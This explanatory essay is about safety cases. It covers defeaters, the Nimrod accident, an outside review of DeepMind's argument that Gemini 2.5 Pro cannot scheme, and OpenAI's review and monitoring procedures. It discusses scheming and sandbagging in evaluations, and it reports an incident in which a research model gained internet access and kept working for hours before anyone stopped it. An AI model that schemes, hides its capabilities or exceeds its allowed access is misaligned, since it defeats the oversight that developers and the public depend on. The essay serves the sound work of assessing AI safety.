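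A defeater is a reason that would make a step in a safety case's argument fail even if its evidence is correct. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) give the example of a claim that a small drone can fly safely in the current wind. Unexpected turbulence at higher altitudes would defeat that claim, even if the wind readings near the ground were accurate. They drew on 46 papers to list 16 things that a record of a defeater should contain, such as who found it, which version of the system it affects, how serious it is, what risk remains after a fix and when it should be reviewed again. They also recommend keeping the objections that reviewers rejected, so that later reviewers can see why. They have tried the format on only two systems, so its benefits are unproven.

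### When the test patients differ from the hospital's own

The vendor in the example reported its result accurately. Its tool flagged 90% of sepsis cases in patients without cancer but only 40% in patients with cancer, whose temperatures and blood counts are often abnormal anyway. One in ten of the vendor's sepsis patients had cancer, which gives the overall result:

(0.9 × 90%) + (0.1 × 40%) = 85%

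At the hospital that wants to buy the tool, half of the sepsis patients have cancer:

(0.5 × 90%) + (0.5 × 40%) = 65%

The tool would miss 35 of every 100 cases there instead of 15, so the first sub-claim is false. The second may be false for the same reason. If abnormal readings set off 30 alarms a day on a ward, compared with 12 in the vendor's trial, nurses may not reach 90% of them in time. The first version of Epic's sepsis model similarly did worse in hospitals with more cancer patients.

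The hospital could check the assumption by running the tool silently on its own patients. If the true rate is 65%, the tool would normally flag between 117 and 143 of 200 sepsis cases, well short of the 160 required. The hospital could also narrow the top claim to wards with few cancer patients, where the tool should flag nearly 90% of cases. That would make the tool less useful, but the evidence would support the claim.

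### The Nimrod and the argument over safety cases

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, probably because escaping fuel had reached a very hot air duct. All 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the Ministry of Defence had produced a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005.

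Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who investigated for the British government, reported in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so writing the safety case became a paperwork exercise to confirm this. BAE Systems left more than 40% of the hazards "open" and more than 30% "unclassified", and did not make the scale of the gaps clear to the ministry. QinetiQ, a defence company acting as independent adviser, supported the work without reading BAE's reports. Haddon-Cave thought a proper safety case had been the best chance to find the design flaw before it killed anyone.

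He wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and easier to understand. He also proposed calling them "risk cases" so that their authors would look for risks instead of support for a conclusion they had already reached.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, wrote in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to notice evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. She wanted engineers to try instead to show how the system could cause harm. She also pointed out that most writing in favour of safety cases consisted of opinion and anecdote, without serious tests of whether they work.

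Defenders reply that rulebooks don't avoid the problem. A regulator who approves an aircraft because it meets a standard is also relying on the argument that anything meeting the standard is safe, but nobody has to write that argument down. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby accept that bias is a danger. Their method, Assurance 2.0, requires authors to search for defeaters (reasons the argument might be wrong) and encourages reviewers to write "counter-cases", structured arguments that the system is not safe. Defenders also say that the Nimrod document broke the accepted rules for a good safety case. That is true, but if every failed safety case is treated as an improper one, no accident can be evidence against the method.

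The evidence on whether safety cases prevent accidents is weak. Britain began requiring them for offshore oil and gas installations after 167 people died on the Piper Alpha platform in 1988, and it has had no offshore disaster on that scale since. But such disasters were rare before 1988 too, and the industry made other reforms at the same time. Leveson's preferred example, the US Navy's strict SUBSAFE programme, has the same weakness. The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, then introduced SUBSAFE, and has lost no submarine certified under it. But submarines also improved in many other ways over those decades.

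After reviewing practice in six British industries, Mark Sujan and colleagues suggested in *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (2016) that hospitals should use safety cases mainly to make risks explicit, not to prove to a regulator that care is acceptably safe. Nobody has shown that having a safety case makes a product safer, so its existence alone should add little to a reader's trust.

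### An outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

Google DeepMind published a safety case in 2025 about scheming, which means that a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. DeepMind argued that a model would need both stealth and situational awareness to cause severe harm this way. Stealth means acting without its overseers noticing, at the level of the most skilled humans. Situational awareness means knowing enough about itself and its surroundings to plan around them. DeepMind ran five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness, and concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have enough of either, though lacking one would have been sufficient for the argument. DeepMind therefore did not have to prove that the model's aims were good, which would have been harder.

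*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines the argument using Assurance 2.0. The six reviewers came from a London university and two AI governance groups, and each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. They worked from DeepMind's paper, its safety framework and the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card. DeepMind clarified the safety case's top-level claim beforehand and could comment on a draft, but the reviewers had no access to internal safety documents.

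The reviewers praised DeepMind for setting out its argument unusually clearly and naming several objections that could undermine it. But they could not tell which system the argument covered. "AI model" might mean the language model alone, or the model together with its tools, long-term memory and safety filters. The difference matters because a model that is harmless when it can only write text may cause harm when it can run commands. The paper also did not specify how many copies would run or what would happen after an update.

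DeepMind's description of the setting was just as incomplete. DeepMind wrote that the case applied to "internal deployment", which could mean use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It did not list the teams, their tasks or the oversight they would apply. Barrett and colleagues also found no definition of severe harm, so they defined it themselves as more than $1 billion in damage, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident.

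The top claim was also broader than the text behind it. In its diagram, DeepMind claimed that the model could not cause any severe harm, but most of the paper concerned harm through scheming. A reader who saw only the diagram might think the case also covered misuse by people or unintentional mistakes by the model.

One important premise was that people under a company's normal oversight cannot cause severe harm unless they are exceptionally good at hiding what they do. The reviewers found little evidence for this in the paper and offered two counterexamples in which nobody needed to hide anything. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after it installed faulty code.

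The CrowdStrike example is a good objection to the premise as DeepMind worded it, but Knight Capital's loss, although large, falls below the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm. DeepMind could also answer that both were accidents, while its case was about scheming. But oversight that misses a harmful mistake might also miss a deliberate act, so DeepMind would need to explain why its own oversight is better.

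The reviewers considered the test results moderate evidence that the model did badly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacked the same abilities in real use. The stealth tests overlapped so much that they provided less evidence than five separate tests would. DeepMind also had not shown that the model tried its best. If the model was sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on the tests, it would seem less capable than it was.

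More tests of the same kind would be of limited help. Engineers in established industries may need to show that the chance of a catastrophic failure is about one in a billion, and no practical number of tests could show that. The reviewers therefore also wanted other evidence, such as checks on how DeepMind controls changes to its models and whether its safety staff can stop a release.

They also asked when the safety case would expire. DeepMind expected it to hold for immediate successors within four months. But the case depended on the model lacking certain abilities, and DeepMind was working to improve some of them, such as planning and situational awareness, because they make a model more useful.

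This review is severe partly because the reviewers judged the paper by the standard for deciding whether to deploy a model. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the paper for such a decision or published it as research, and for research many of the gaps would matter less. Bloomfield co-created the method they used, so he is not a neutral judge of its value. These reservations do not affect the plainest findings, such as whether the paper defines "severe harm", because any reader can check them.

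Barrett and colleagues recommend that a developer state which decision its safety case supports, describe the system and setting, list the hazards and say how it would reduce them. The developer should also name the weakest part of its argument and the changes that would invalidate the case. If some evidence has to stay secret, the developer should say that it exists, explain its role and show it to trusted reviewers. Barrett and colleagues also want the company, not individual employees, to be the author, since the company is responsible for the release.

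### OpenAI's use of safety cases

OpenAI has started to use safety cases in its own decisions. In September 2026 it wrote that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. It expects safety cases for AI to be harder to make rigorous than those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because complex new behaviour can emerge each time models become more capable.

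*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (卜), a Chinese news report, describes how OpenAI's AI training safety guidelines are meant to work. After one team writes the safety case, another employee looks for weaknesses in it and writes a dissent report with a separate assessment of the risk. The first team has to respond, and then senior leaders review the case. Any one of them can veto the training run. OpenAI also wants a plan ready to pause every affected run if a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case.

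The dissent report directly addresses Leveson's worry about bias. It will be less effective if dissenters fear for their careers, or if leaders under pressure to launch never use their vetoes.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the company's safeguards at each stage of a model's development. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before public release. The review covers both the model and its safeguards, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the decisions.

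OpenAI has published some figures that would be useful evidence in a safety case. It can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. When a research model gained limited internet access on 20 September, monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the model kept working for about two and a half hours. Most of that time passed before anyone stopped the model, so the 35-second figure alone would not have shown how long such an incident could last. OpenAI says its system now stops the work automatically when it detects internet access, which should remove much of the delay.

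These documents describe OpenAI's procedures and safeguards but don't give the full argument for any particular model, so the public can judge the process but not the conclusions. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had failed to publish promised risk assessments, including one on loss of control.

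Some outside reviewers will get more access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the first four organisations to work inside the company. Chief executive Sam Altman had promised assessors "employee-like access". In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics told NPR that only two of the four seemed free to talk to staff and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to employees outside the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

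Narrow access may be enough to check a specific claim, such as how often a monitor misses bad behaviour. But it seriously limits the search for defeaters, because the most useful objection may come from an employee the assessors did not know to ask to speak to.

### Confidence when steps share an assumption

OpenAI relies on several layers of protection, so that if one fails, another can prevent or limit the harm. This works less well if the layers can fail together. 日本時事新聞 reports that in the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents used the same internal service to communicate with each other and to reach the internet.

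Lines of argument can also fail together. DeepMind needed only one of its two findings to be right. If a reader thinks each finding has a 10% chance of being wrong and treats them as independent, the chance that both are wrong is 1%, which gives 99% confidence in that part of the case. But both findings assume that the model tried its best. Suppose there is a 6% chance that it was sandbagging in both sets of tests, and that this accounts for six of the ten percentage points of doubt about each finding. The chance that both are wrong is then slightly over 6%, about six times as high, and confidence drops to about 94%.

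Multiplying also misleads when every step has to be right, as in the hospital's safety case. Suppose the hospital is 95% confident in each of its three sub-claims, provided that its patients resemble the vendor's:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 86%

If the developer is only 70% sure that the patients are similar, and the case fails if they are not, its confidence in the top claim should be 70% of 86%, or about 60%. Leaving out the assumption makes the case look much stronger than it is.

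The opposite mistake is to count the assumption twice. The hospital could reduce its confidence in each of the two affected sub-claims to 67% and then multiply all three figures, which gives 42%. This is too low, because both sub-claims depend on the same assumption, that patients at the two sets of hospitals are similar. An author can avoid both mistakes by listing the assumption as a separate step with its own evidence.

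Such numbers are useful for seeing how much an assumption matters, but they are poor measurements of safety. In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed methods for calculating confidence in safety arguments and showed that these methods can give implausible results. Barrett and colleagues used words such as "weak" and "moderate" instead of percentages, partly because their pieces of evidence overlapped.

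### What to look for in a safety case

Some features of a safety case are much more informative when they are missing. One example is a clear definition of the system the case covers. A definition is easy to write, so including one is weak evidence of good work, but a developer that leaves it out has not said what it is claiming. Suppose, using invented figures, that 95% of sound cases and 70% of unsound ones include a clear definition. A reader who initially gives a case a 50% chance of being sound would raise that to only 58% after finding a definition, but lower it to 14% after finding none.

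The table applies the same reasoning to other features. The sizes are judgements, not measurements.

| What to look for | If present | If missing |
|---|---|---|
| A defined system, setting and level of harm | Small rise in trust | Large fall |
| Evidence from the setting where people will use the system | Large rise | Moderate fall |
| Defeaters, each with an answer or an estimate of the remaining risk | Moderate rise | Moderate fall |
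| Lines of evidence that do not share an assumption | Moderate rise | Treat them as one line of evidence |
| An expiry date, and changes that would trigger a new review | Small rise | Moderate fall, or a large one if the system has since changed |
| A review by outsiders who saw the evidence, tried to break the argument and could publish | Large rise if the argument survived | Moderate fall |
| An occasion when the process delayed or stopped a release | Moderate rise | Small fall if the process is new |

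An author who lists defeaters deserves credit only for the ones they address. Tesla, for example, admitted that its crash comparison left out several factors, which helped readers see the comparison's weaknesses but did not strengthen it. Some security details have to stay private, so a missing item should reduce a reader's trust less if the developer says the evidence exists and a named outsider has checked it.

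The last row matters because if a review process approves every system, we can't tell whether it would catch an unsafe one. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October while it investigated the internet access, which shows that it will accept some delay after something has visibly gone wrong. Blocking a system solely because the argument for its safety was weak, before any incident, would be better evidence that safety cases affect OpenAI's decisions.
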